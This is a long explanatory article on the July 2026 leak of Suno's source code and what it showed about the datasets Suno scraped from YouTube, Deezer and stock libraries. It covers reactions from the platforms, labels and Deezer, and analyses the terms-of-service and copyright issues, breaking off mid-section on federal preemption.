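# How YouTube, Deezer, record labels and artists reacted to the July 2026 Suno leak

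## What did the leak show, and what was already known?

Suno, a company based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has an AI model that generates complete songs from text prompts. A user types a description (genre, mood, story, lyrics if they have any) and gets two finished audio files within seconds. The company released a test version on the chat service Discord in July 2023 and later added a website. That December it announced a deal with Microsoft to build the tool into the Copilot chatbot. Suno (2026) said in a court filing of 1 September that more than 12 million people had made music with the tool. Users get ten songs a day for free, 500 a month for $8 or 2,000 a month for $24. MusicRadar's July 2026 article *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* put the number of paying subscribers at over two million and the company's valuation at $5.4 billion.

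Suno's model had to be trained on a great many recordings, and where Suno got them has been in dispute since June 2024, when the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued it. On 15 July 2026 the news site 404 Media published details of source code that a hacker had taken from Suno. The code listed the names and sizes of audio collections from YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer, the lyrics site Genius and several music libraries. Some of the companies and musicians with a stake in that music have since sued Suno, and others have licensed their music to it. Their responses differed partly because they did not all learn the same thing from the leak. The major labels already knew much of what it showed.

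### The breach

The hacker, who goes by ellie.191, professed no particular motive, saying "I like to hack anything and everything." According to Music Business Worldwide's retelling in *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, ellie.191 got in by infecting one Suno employee with Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through the ready-made software components programmers install. It collects any logins it finds for cloud services and for GitHub, where many companies keep their code. The hacker used those logins to reach Suno's source code and customer list.

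The breach happened on 25 November 2025, and the stolen customer data included over 55 million email addresses, according to the entry *Suno* (2026) on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked. Suno detected the intrusion that month. The public learned of it nearly eight months later, from 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*.

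There is little reason to doubt that the code is real. Suno confirmed the incident to 404 Media and said it "primarily involved outdated source code". In the published parts of its statement, Suno did not dispute any of the figures. 404 Media wrote that the code "appears to be from 2023 and 2024".

### What was in the code

Most of the detail comes from comments, the notes programmers leave for each other in code. In one file, a comment lists the sources the program would pull from ("genius_hq, youtube_music, freesound, jamendo, imp, deezer, ytm_tagged") and adds that "non-music will be filtered out". Comments in another file give the sizes of nine datasets in hours. 404 Media published the names and hours below, and the percentages are calculated from those hours.

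| Dataset | Where the name points | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | apparently YouTube Music | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 29.8% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock library that Shutterstock owns | 62,117 | 16.3% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | Genius | 17,615 | 4.6% |
| deezer | Deezer | 12,287 | 3.2% |
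| jamendo | Jamendo, a licensing platform in Luxembourg | 3,726 | 1.0% |
| freesound | Freesound, a library of sound clips | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music service | 103 | under 0.1% |
| Total | | 381,813 | |

Playing all the audio without a break would take 43.6 years. The two YouTube sets make up about 70% of the hours. Deezer accounts for about 3%, despite its prominence in the headlines.

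A file named "youtube_music" listed 2,013,545 music clips as taken in as of its last update. Dividing the youtube_music dataset's 113,879 hours by that count gives an average of 3.4 minutes per clip, about the length of a pop song. That would suggest Suno was saving whole songs rather than snippets, but the clip count and the hours come from different files, and nothing shows that they refer to the same day or the same version of the collection.

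The total may also count some audio more than once. Two of the nine sets, youtube_music and ytm_tagged, seem to come from the same service, and "tagged" could easily mean that ytm_tagged holds labelled copies of songs that are also in youtube_music. At worst, ytm_tagged contains every hour of youtube_music, which would reduce the total to about 268,000 hours, or 30.6 years, and YouTube's share to 57%. A popular song could also appear in the Deezer set, the Genius set and both YouTube sets. So 381,813 hours is an upper limit on the distinct audio in these nine collections. YouTube is the largest source whether or not its two sets overlap.

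The list in these comments is probably not an upper limit on what Suno trained on. Suno has said in court that it used "tens of millions" of recordings. At 3.4 minutes per recording, the whole list comes to fewer than seven million. Even 20 million songs of that length would fill about 1.1 million hours, three times what the list contains. Either many of the recordings were short, or Suno had a lot of audio that the list doesn't cover. 404 Media described the material as showing the scope of "at least some of the scraping", meaning the automated, bulk collection of content from websites.

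Suno's programs also searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get clean vocals. They sent requests to YouTube through proxies from a company called Bright Data. A proxy service routes traffic through other internet addresses, so requests reach a website from many places instead of one, which makes heavy downloading harder to spot and block. Bright Data's role first became public in the 15 July report, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by Blurred Lines lawyer Richard Busch*.

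Suno also tried to download about a million hours of podcasts. It used a directory called PodcastIndex to list some 420,000 shows, each with at least five half-hour episodes. Five half-hours from each show would come to 1.05 million hours, so Suno may have planned to take roughly that much from every one. A million hours is more than two and a half times the music total, but the podcasts have attracted far less attention. Suno also builds models that generate speech, and podcasts would be an obvious source for those, but the published details don't show why Suno wanted them or how many it got.

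### What the code leaves open

The largest gap is how Suno obtained the material that did not come from YouTube, which 404 Media could not tell from the files. This matters a lot for Deezer and Pond5. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that both require payment for access, but streaming services and stock libraries also commonly offer free previews. A total in hours doesn't distinguish full tracks from a much larger number of previews. The Deezer set would contain about 217,000 songs if they were full tracks at the 3.4-minute average, or nearly 1.5 million if they were 30-second excerpts.

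Pond5 says it has 2.5 million music tracks. At the same 3.4 minutes per track, 62,117 hours would be about 1.1 million tracks, or 44% of the library. This is consistent with 404 Media's reading that Suno took a substantial portion of the library.

The Genius entry is also odd, because Genius publishes lyrics and hosts no recordings of its own. The 17,615 hours of "genius_hq" audio must have come from somewhere else, or through the site's player, which lets Apple Music subscribers play songs. Suno may have matched lyrics from Genius with audio it had found elsewhere, which would be another source of double counting.

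A dataset's name also doesn't prove that Suno scraped the website of that name. Jamendo is the clearest case. On 29 June 2026, sixteen days before the leak became public, it sued Suno over a ready-made collection of roughly 55,600 tracks that it says Suno could use only for non-commercial academic purposes. The 3,726 hours listed in the leak would average four minutes per track across that collection. That is a very plausible song length, so the "jamendo" line probably refers to the same collection, which Suno could have downloaded in one go. Jamendo's complaint would be no weaker, but it would be about breaking a licence rather than scraping its site.

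The leaked code dates from 2023 and 2024, when Suno was building its first successful products. The company released version 3 of its model in March 2024, version 3.5 in May and version 4 in November. The reported comments do not link any dataset to a particular version, and they can't show what Suno collected afterwards.

### What was already public

Nearly two years before the leak, Suno had acknowledged in court that it probably trained on the labels' recordings. In its August 2024 answer to their complaint in Massachusetts federal court, Suno (2024) said it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". It called it "no secret" that this data presumably included the labels' recordings. It said the case was "not a 'whodunnit'", as its lawyers wanted to argue about whether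 the copying was lawful rather than whether it had happened.

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which coordinates the labels' suit, called this "a major concession", 404 Media reported at the time in *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on 'Essentially All Music'*. But Suno did not name any websites in that filing or explain how it had copied the songs.

YouTube became part of the case the following year. On 19 September 2025 the labels asked the court for permission to add a claim that Suno had got its copies by stream ripping, which means saving music as a file from a streaming service that only offers it for listening. Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add 'Stream Ripping' Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025) covered the motion three days later. The labels only proposed the claim in September 2025, although many reports on the leak, including Music Business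 Worldwide's, say they filed it then. The judge allowed it on 18 August 2026 and the labels filed it a week later, so at the time of the leak the accusation was public but the judge had not yet ruled on whether to allow it.

Suno had already told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube, using free, open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. The judge's August 2026 order records this, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. 404 Media was right that the hacked data confirmed the RIAA's accusation, but the labels behind that accusation had known this from Suno for fourteen months. By May 2026 they had also searched Suno's training data with audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its sound, and had found 61,026 of their recordings in it. That is better evidence about the labels' own songs than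 anything in the leaked comments, which give hours of audio but no titles.

A German case supported the same conclusion. GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025, and the court heard the case in March 2026. According to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS, nobody contested that Suno had trained on the six well-known songs at issue, which it had ripped from YouTube.

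People who followed the subject less closely had hints too. Gizmodo's *Suno AI rep turns the internet against Suno AI with one simple post* cited a Billboard report about a pitch deck, allegedly sent to investors, that listed Suno's total spending on training music as $2,000. *Artists can now check whether their music has been used to train AI* (Ross, 2026) described a tool The Atlantic launched in June 2026 to search for songs in datasets that AI music developers use. The Atlantic's investigation covered companies such as Google and Stability AI, and because of it many musicians were already looking themselves up when the Suno story broke.

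The leak still added substantially to what was already known. The names of the sources other than YouTube were mostly new, as were the sizes of the collections, the proxies, the a cappella searches and the podcasts. The report was far more informative for Deezer, Genius and Pond5 than for Universal or Sony, which had been reading Suno's documents for a year or more.

### Suno's reply

A Suno spokesperson told 404 Media that its models had trained on "publicly available music files and related metadata" from third-party websites on the open internet, as the company had already stated in public filings. The spokesperson said the stolen code was outdated and "no longer in use at Suno". According to the spokesperson, Suno deliberately leaves artist names out as a category of training metadata, and its filters block prompts that contain the names of artists, songs or albums. The blog post *Suno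 Hack and Audio Scraping* reproduces that part of the statement at length.

The answer may well be accurate about the code, but it hardly makes the leak less relevant. A recording affects a model during training, and deleting the program that downloaded the recording years ago doesn't undo that effect.

Whether the training data was "publicly available" is harder to assess. The quoted part of Suno's July statement refers to its filings but does not repeat its 2024 assurance about paywalls and passwords. The clearest indication of what Suno means by that assurance is its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, a notice about its speech models that California law requires. In it, the company says that it "does not create login credentials for the purpose of obtaining training data". On this reading, anything a website sends to a visitor without an account counts as publicly available. That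 would include most of YouTube and free previews on Deezer or Pond5, but not full tracks behind a paywall. If Suno took those full tracks, what it told the court in 2024 was wrong. As far as 404 Media could tell, the leaked files don't show whether it took previews or full tracks.

The equivalent notice for Suno's music models, the *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, reports more than 100 million music files. It lists their sources as users' content and activity, licensed material and some instrument samples, but not music from the open web. The notice may describe newer models than those of 2023 and 2024. However, a spokesperson said in July 2026 that Suno's models had trained on files from third-party websites, and did not limit the statement to particular models, which is hard to reconcile with the notice.

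In its court filing of 1 September, Suno formally admitted that it had obtained audio from YouTube "for use as training data using YT-DLP". This was a required response to the labels' newly amended complaint rather than a reaction to the leak, and Suno had already disclosed the same fact to the labels in May 2025.

### Who owns what, and what fair use means

A recorded song normally involves two separate copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and lyrics), and a music publisher usually owns or administers it. The other covers the recording, and a record label usually owns it. If two bands record the same song, there are three copyrights, one for the composition and one for each recording. Suno's 2024 filing includes the example of "Johnny B. Goode". Universal sued over its recording of the song, but two unrelated publishers apparently hold the rights to the composition. Musicians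 who release their own work may hold both copyrights, and many others have signed one or both away.

Publishers and songwriters often leave the licensing of their compositions to a collecting society, which licenses a huge catalogue at once and passes on the money. GEMA does this in Germany and SOCAN in Canada.

The two copyrights also protect against different things. Under US law, a new recording that only imitates the sounds of an old one does not infringe the copyright in the old recording, however close the resemblance. The major labels have therefore focused on the copies Suno made for training, and they stated in their 2024 complaint that they were not claiming its output infringed their recordings. A generated song can still infringe the copyright in a composition if it reproduces a protected melody or lyric, no matter who appears to be singing. GEMA based much of its German case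 on such outputs.

Suno defends its training copies in the US as fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno says its copies were an invisible step in making new, non-infringing music, and compares them to Google's scanning of library books to build a search index, which a US appeals court allowed in 2015. The labels' strongest counterargument is market harm. A search index sends people to books, whereas Suno produces songs that listeners can play instead of the labels' own. The labels warned in their complaint that machine-made music would "directly compete with, cheapen, and ultimately drown out" real recordings. The leaked list adds little to this argument, since Suno had already conceded copying on a huge scale.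 It matters more to the dispute over how Suno got the files, which the labels treat as a separate wrong that fair use cannot excuse.

YouTube and Deezer supplied, willingly or not, much of the audio on the list, but they mostly don't own the songs or the recordings, which they stream under licence from the owners. Their main defences against a scraper are their terms of service (the contract a platform sets for anyone who uses it) and whatever technical barriers they put up.

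## What did YouTube and Deezer say and do?

Neither YouTube nor Deezer appears to have commented publicly on the leak. Deezer announced new rules on AI music on 21 July 2026, six days after 404 Media's report, and its chief executive discussed AI music on French radio the same morning. But the announcement was about AI-generated songs uploaded to Deezer, and did not mention the recordings that Suno may have taken from the service.

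### YouTube

At least four outlets covered the leak within two days without quoting YouTube or its owner, Google. Music Business Worldwide quoted Suno's statement at length but included none from a platform. TechRadar's *Suno trained its AI on millions of songs from YouTube Music* quoted two Reddit users, one of whom called the practice "staggering theft", but nobody from YouTube. *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer* (Ross, 2026) and *La plus populaire des IA musicales a été entraînée sur des millions* (Bada, 2026), a report for the French technology site 01net, also had no comment from any platform. YouTube may have commented to another outlet, though a formal statement would have been harder to miss.

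The claims about YouTube's protections in the coverage come from the labels and 01net, although they can leave the impression that YouTube itself has accused Suno. Music Business Worldwide was summarising the labels' complaint when it described YouTube's "rolling cipher" as encryption "designed to block unauthorized downloading". Bada wrote that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to get past YouTube's protections against scraping, which is 01net's interpretation of the leaked code and a reasonable one. YouTube is in a better position to know what happened, since it may have records showing whether it noticed Suno's traffic in 2023 and 2024 and whether it blocked any of it.

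In April 2024, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that it would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms of service if OpenAI had used YouTube videos to train Sora, its video generator. He said he did not know whether it had. Suno admitted in a court filing on 1 September 2026 that it obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP. If Mohan's view has not changed, YouTube presumably thinks Suno broke its terms, but this is an inference from his comment about OpenAI.

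YouTube has also left the lawsuit over its own download protection to Universal and Sony. Similarly, a 404 Media report that the chipmaker Nvidia had scraped YouTube for training data led others to bring a class action against Nvidia in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide.

Technical countermeasures are harder to judge from outside. YouTube could have strengthened its defences against downloading since July without announcing it, to avoid showing developers of download tools what to work on.

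YouTube has not explained its silence, but the best guess is that Google has a similar problem. OECD's *Google Sued Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on YouTube Music* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a suit by independent musicians who say Google trained its music model Lyria 3 on songs they had uploaded to YouTube. Google replies that YouTube's terms give it a licence to do that. If YouTube had defended the musicians whose songs Suno took in July, reporters would have asked why Google could use the same songs. Google's answer would be consistent, since it claims a permission that Suno never had, but it would not win over many musicians.

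The labels' case gives Google another reason to be careful about what it says publicly. Part of the case depends on what the rolling cipher does and what it is for. YouTube's engineers are the obvious people to ask about that, and lawyers on either side could quote a careless public remark. YouTube's silence also doesn't rule out that it is helping the labels in private, for example with technical evidence.

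### Deezer's new rules

The streaming service Deezer regularly publishes counts of the AI songs it receives. Its 21 July release, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), reported about 90,000 a day in June. On peak days, AI songs made up more than half of all new music uploaded to the service. Deezer said it would now remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had played for at least six months.

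Deezer did not mention the leak or the scraping of its own service in the release. It named Suno only as an example of a generator whose songs it can detect. Alexis Lanternier, the chief executive, spoke about protecting the rights of artists and songwriters, but in connection with fraud and AI songs taking a share of their royalties.

Lanternier was also a guest on the French radio station RTL that morning. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) quotes Deezer as insisting that "the battle is not lost" against the mass arrival of AI songs. The headline and summary mention neither Suno nor the leak, but the interview lasted nearly eight minutes, so Lanternier may have covered more than the summary does.

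Deezer announced its removal rules six days after the leak, but it would very probably have done so that week even if nobody had hacked Suno. It had published figures similar to those in the announcement on 29 January and 20 April, so a July update was due anyway, and this one reported a milestone from June.

In earlier releases, Deezer reported that AI songs had grown from 18% of uploads in April 2025 to 28% in September (Deezer, 2025), 34% in November (Deezer, 2025) and 39% in January 2026 (Deezer, 2026). The starting point of 10,000 tracks a day comes from Deezer's April 2026 release, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

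| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | over 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | over 60,000 | about 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | about 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

The number of other tracks has barely changed in a year and a half, so AI songs have added to the usual supply of music without visibly replacing any of it. The last column also includes some songs made with help from AI, because Deezer's system is designed to detect fully AI-generated songs and doesn't usually tag those that musicians made with some AI assistance.

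AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. At the 85% rate, real people playing AI songs would account for less than half a percent of all plays. Fraudsters usually upload songs and have software play them over and over. Streaming services generally pay rights holders from a common pool according to their share of plays, so fake plays take money from everyone else.

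The same figures suggest that AI songs account for a minority of fraudulent plays on Deezer. In 2025, 8% of all plays were fraudulent. Even at the top of the range, fraudulent plays of AI songs come to about 2.6% of all plays, or a third of the fraudulent ones. The July removal rules do not cover the other recordings involved, although Deezer withholds royalties for fraudulent plays of any kind.

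The six-month rule could be the more drastic of the two. Deezer wrote in April that most of the AI tracks it receives are never played, so the rule would eventually remove the majority of them. At June's pace, Deezer would receive nearly 33 million AI tracks in a year, compared with the 13.4 million it tagged in 2025. AI songs with real listeners, including those made with Suno, can stay on Deezer, but their albums are labeled and Deezer doesn't recommend them.

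### The detection tool

All of these figures come from a tool that Deezer has run since January 2025. AI generators leave small traces in their audio that software can find but people usually can't hear. The traces differ between generators, so the tool can also identify which model made a song. Deezer excludes the songs it detects from algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It began labelling them for listeners in June 2025, as SHOOTonline's *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* (2025) reported.

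Deezer says the tool is 99.8% accurate. It misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human-made tracks. At June's volumes, about 180 AI songs a day would get through and at most nine genuine songs would be mislabelled, which could add up to more than 3,000 mislabelled songs a year. These mistakes now have worse consequences, because an obscure musician could lose a wrongly flagged song from the service altogether after six months without plays.

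The tool can recognise a song as Suno's work, but it can't tell which recordings Suno's model learned from, so Deezer could not have used it to find out that its own name was on Suno's list. Deezer could use it to work out how many of the 90,000 songs a day come from Suno. The July release does not include that number, which would be very useful to anyone arguing about the effect of Suno's training on the market for music.

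Deezer also sells its AI-music detection tool, which it has licensed to other companies since January 2026. Billboard uses the tool to check which songs in its charts are AI-generated, and the French collecting society Sacem has tested it. In June 2026 Deezer launched a detector that checks playlists from other major streaming services. This doesn't make the upload figures wrong, but every press release about AI music uploads also advertises the tool that measures them. A release about Suno's scraping would not have promoted the tool and might have raised questions about Deezer's own security.

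### Why Deezer might have kept quiet

Deezer's silence is odder than YouTube's, because Deezer had taken a public position on this issue. In September 2025 and April 2026 it described itself as the only streaming platform to have signed the global statement on AI training. This one-sentence declaration from 2024 calls the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI an unjust threat to the people who made them, and says it must not be allowed. Three months after Deezer's April statement, the leak revealed its name in the source code of Suno, a company accused of such unlicensed training.

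Deezer left its usual mention of the statement out of the July release. The omission may not be significant, because the release still included the finding that listeners want artists to be paid when AI companies train on their music. A company trying to avoid the subject would probably have cut that too.

The most plausible reason for Deezer's silence, though this is again an inference, is that it had little to gain from a statement and might not have known what to say. The leaked files do not show how Suno got the audio. If Suno took full tracks, it got them out of a paid service, and the labels that license their music to Deezer would want to know how. If Suno took free previews, Deezer would have been complaining about clips it gives to anyone. To find out which, Deezer might have had to search traffic records from 2023 or 2024, if it still had them. Deezer also does not own the recordings,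 so others have stronger legal claims.

Deezer's ownership suggests a more suspicious explanation. Access Industries, the billionaire Len Blavatnik's holding company, bought Warner Music in 2011 and kept control after Warner went public in 2020. Access was also Deezer's largest shareholder when Deezer listed in Paris in 2022. Warner now licenses music to Suno, so Access has an interest in Suno doing well, and a Deezer campaign against Suno would not obviously serve that interest.

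But there is no sign that Access influenced how Deezer handled the leak, and Deezer's conduct doesn't fit the theory well. Deezer regularly names Suno as a source of the AI songs it detects. It has removed those songs from its recommendations and now plans to delete many of them. A shareholder who wanted to protect Suno would have had much more reason to stop these measures than to stop a press statement about a two-year-old dataset. Warner also benefits when Deezer keeps AI songs from taking a share of royalties, so Access's interests are mixed.

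### The November survey

On 17 November, Deezer released its second annual survey on AI music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Again, neither the headline findings nor Lanternier's comments addressed the leak. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, of whom 6,672 used music streaming. The first survey, in October 2025, covered the same number of people in the same countries. Ipsos ran it online among adults aged 18 to 65, with quotas to make each national sample representative.

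About 80% of respondents wanted AI music to be labelled, including songs people make with AI's help, and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. The share who feared a loss of creativity rose three points to 67%, and opposition to letting AI songs into the main charts rose from 52% to 60%. Even so, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down five points from the year before.

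Opinion moved most in the United States. There, 37% of people now saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year, and 51% expected it to play a significant part in music creation, down 11 points. The published figures don't show whether the lawsuits or the leak contributed to these falls, and Americans had a year of other news about AI to react to. Brazilians remained much keener, with 61% calling AI a valuable tool, against 35% across all eight countries.

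In the release, Deezer contrasted the 74% of streaming users who believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists with the 57% who it said "actually do". The 74% comes from the survey, while the 57% comes from Deezer's records of a different group, about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October. Even if the two groups were alike, the figures would only show that at least 31% of listeners were mistaken, since the rest of the 57% could be people who already suspected they had AI-generated music in their playlists.

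False alarms could also account for part of the 57%. At the error rate Deezer gives, a newcomer with 1,000 saved songs, all by humans, would have up to a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag, which is too low to explain most of the result. A newcomer also needs only one AI song to count toward the 57%, so the figure is weak evidence of how much AI music these people play.

Deezer has had more attention for a result from the first survey, that 97% of people could not tell AI music from human music. The test used two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant sorting all three correctly, guessing at random would succeed one time in eight, so a 3% pass rate would be worse than chance. That would fit with people mistaking AI songs for human ones, and would help explain the demand for labels. However, listeners can learn from a label only what made the song, not whether the generator's developer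 paid for its training data.

### Genius, Pond5, Freesound and IMSLP

The early coverage also contains no response from Genius, Pond5's owner Shutterstock, Freesound or the International Music Score Library Project (IMSLP). All four have had much less press than Deezer, although the IMSLP and Genius datasets were larger than Deezer's and Pond5's was five times the size of Deezer's.

Shutterstock, Genius, Freesound and IMSLP would not all have the same complaint. Shutterstock probably has the most to lose commercially, because it sells AI developers the right to train on its libraries, and its Pond5 library was the largest source on Suno's list after YouTube. Genius is in a weaker position because the rights to lyrics belong mostly to songwriters and their publishers, although Bada pointed out that lyrics have the same legal protection as any other part of a song. Freesound's users upload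 their clips under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse the material on conditions the uploader chooses. IMSLP is best known for scores old enough to be out of copyright, though a modern recording of an old piece can have its own copyright.

Freesound and IMSLP may have stayed quiet partly because of cost, since they are free services without a large company's legal budget. Jamendo, a smaller library, did sue Suno, but it had its own licence terms to rely on and filed its suit before the leak.

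## Did Suno break the platforms' terms of service, and who could enforce them?

Suno did several things that YouTube's terms of service forbid, and it has admitted the most important one. It is much less clear whether anyone could win a lawsuit over these breaches. YouTube would have to show that Suno had agreed to the terms, the terms set a one-year deadline for suing, and US copyright law may rule out the claim. It is also uncertain whether Suno broke Deezer's terms, because the leaked files don't show how Suno got the audio.

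### What YouTube's terms forbid

The leaked code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, and YouTube changed its terms once in that time. *Declaration of Andrew H. Schapiro in Support of Google LLC's Motion* (Schapiro, 2026), a statement by one of Google's lawyers in the suit over its music model Lyria 3, lists versions of the terms from 5 January 2022 and 15 December 2023. The later version was still in force in June 2026.

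YouTube's newer *Terms of Service* (2023) allows people to "view or listen to Content" for "personal, non-commercial use". They may not download anything unless the service expressly authorises it, or YouTube and (where relevant) the rights holders agree in writing. Suno has admitted downloading audio with YT-DLP, which is not a feature of YouTube, and does not appear to have claimed that anyone gave it permission.

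YouTube's 2017 *Terms of Service* already barred users from downloading content unless YouTube displayed a download link for it. The January 2022 version almost certainly had a similar ban, so it probably makes little difference whether Suno took a particular song in 2023 or 2024.

The 2023 terms also forbid access by "automated means (such as robots, botnets or scrapers)", except by public search engines that follow YouTube's instructions to crawlers and anyone with written permission. Suno's search and download programs were clearly automated. The terms don't mention proxies, so using Bright Data's was not a separate breach, but it suggests that Suno expected YouTube to block its programs without them.

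The clause on commercial use applies less clearly. It forbids using YouTube "to view or listen to Content" except for personal, non-commercial purposes, and a program that saves a file arguably isn't viewing or listening to it. This argument probably wouldn't help Suno much, because the terms allow little besides viewing and listening.

Users also promise not to circumvent features that restrict copying. The labels make an overlapping claim against Suno under section 1201, the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protection. The contract is broader than the statute because it covers interference with any part of the service.

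### Had Suno agreed to them?

YouTube could only sue for breach of contract if it had a contract with Suno. Its terms bar anyone who does not accept them from using the service, but people can browse and search YouTube without an account, and so without clicking "I agree". US courts readily enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept. They are less willing to enforce terms that a website only links to, unless the user clearly knew about them. Suno would struggle to persuade a judge that a company downloading millions of songs did not know YouTube had rules about it.

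Bright Data won a similar case in January 2024, when a federal judge in California found in *Meta v. Bright Data* that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit it from scraping public data while logged out. Suno could argue the same. If its engineers collected music without creating logins, as the company says it does for its speech models, they may never have accepted YouTube's terms while scraping.

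However, YouTube's terms make it harder than Meta's did to argue that the rules apply only to people who have logged in. They describe browsing without an account as a way to "use parts of the Service", and they say the agreement continues to apply to people who lose their accounts and keep watching without one.

Timing may be a bigger problem. The terms give both sides one year to sue after a claim arises, instead of the four years California law normally allows for a written contract. For downloads in 2023 and 2024, that year ended by the end of 2025. YouTube could reply that the year should start only when it could have discovered the breach. Courts sometimes accept this if the other side hid what it was doing, and the proxies would support that argument. But the labels publicly accused Suno of ripping songs from YouTube in September 2025. A year starting then has already ended, though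 one starting with the leak would run until July 2027.

The deadline is part of the contract, so Suno would be relying on terms it might also deny having accepted. Defendants can make both arguments in the alternative, and often do. Under its terms, YouTube does not give up its rights by failing to act at once, but that clause doesn't extend the deadline.

Even if YouTube won, its damages might be small, because contract damages normally compensate for a loss. If each of the two million clips that Suno logged had cost YouTube one cent in advertising revenue, the total would be about $20,000. An order to stop scraping could be worth more if Suno was still doing it.

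### Deezer, Pond5 and the paywalls

Deezer's terms are stricter than YouTube's, at least now. In a copy from September 2025, its conditions for people who subscribe through partner companies allow listening only "within a private and family circle" and forbid "any download or attempt to download", apart from the temporary copies that subscribers can play offline in the app. Users also promise not to extract works with scripts or robots for "training machine learning models or artificial intelligence models".

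That last clause describes Suno's conduct exactly, but Deezer may not have had it when Suno collected the audio. The copy of the terms is from a year or more after the leaked code, and many companies added AI clauses in those years. A ban on downloading is more likely to have been in place then, since a streaming service has always needed one.

Suno's 2024 statement that it respected paywalls could be true even though, as Music Business Worldwide pointed out, Deezer and Pond5 charge for access, because Deezer also has previews and a free mode. According to Deezer's *Offer Terms and Conditions of Use*, some people use the free mode after losing a family subscription. Suno could have got the audio in at least five ways, with different consequences.

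| How Suno got the audio | Did it respect the paywall? | Had it accepted Deezer's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Previews, without an account | Yes | Doubtful |
| Full tracks, with a free account | Yes, there was none to cross | Yes |
| Full tracks, with a paid account | It paid, but only for the right to listen | Yes |
| Full tracks, by getting round the login | No | Doubtful |
| A collection that someone else had made | Suno may never have met it | Doubtful |

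If Suno never logged in to Deezer, as Suno's statement implies, Deezer would have trouble showing that the two companies had a contract. Deezer's contract claim would be strongest if Suno had opened an account, clicked to accept the terms and then downloaded the songs anyway.

A few facts would settle most of this. The number of files in the Deezer dataset would give their average length, and an average of 30 seconds would mean they were previews. Deezer gives its Premium subscribers most tracks as FLAC files, which keep full CD quality, so FLAC files in Suno's collection would point to subscriber-level access. Login details in the scraping code would show that Suno used an account, and Deezer's records might show whose it was. Pond5 sells licences to its tracks, so Suno would have receipts if it had paid for them. The labels' lawyers, who have searched Suno's training data, may already know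 some of the answers.

Deezer's ban on data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, might be enforceable in the European Union even against a scraper who never agreed to its terms. EU copyright law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and a valid reservation applies to everyone. Deezer's ban is worded as such a reservation and covers its whole site and app. However, Deezer doesn't own most of the recordings, and Suno would presumably argue that it copied them in the United States, where the EU rule does not apply.

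### Why labels and musicians can't sue over the terms

A contract normally gives rights only to the parties who made it. If Suno accepted YouTube's terms, it made its promises to YouTube, so neither Universal nor a musician whose song Suno downloaded can sue for breach of those terms. YouTube and Deezer do not appear to have sued Suno for breaching their terms.

Someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties meant it to benefit that person. Musicians could point out that YouTube's download rule requires the permission of "the respective rights holders" in some cases, which suggests that the rule is partly meant to protect them. This argument is probably too weak, because the terms give rights holders no power to enforce the rule, and a court would want some sign that YouTube and its users intended them to have that power.

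YouTube's terms still help musicians in another way, because uploading a song did not license Suno to train on it. Someone who uploads a song also licenses it to YouTube's other users, and Suno might have tried to rely on that licence. But the licence covers only what YouTube's features allow, such as playing or embedding a video, and it expressly gives users no right to use the content "independent of the Service". Suno therefore needs fair use, or some other defence, to justify the training.

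People who find their work in scraped data therefore tend to sue under copyright law rather than for breach of the platforms' terms. For example, YouTube creators have accused Apple, in a proposed class action, of scraping millions of videos to train its AI. According to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*, the creators rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that contains section 1201, and Apple argues that they sued under the wrong part of it.

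### When copyright law displaces a contract

If YouTube sued in time and proved that Suno had accepted its terms, Suno's best defence would probably be that federal copyright law preempts the claim. Contract law in the US is state law, and the Copyright Act overrides any state-law right that is "equivalent" to copyright. Without this rule, a state could forbid copying that Congress had chosen to allow.

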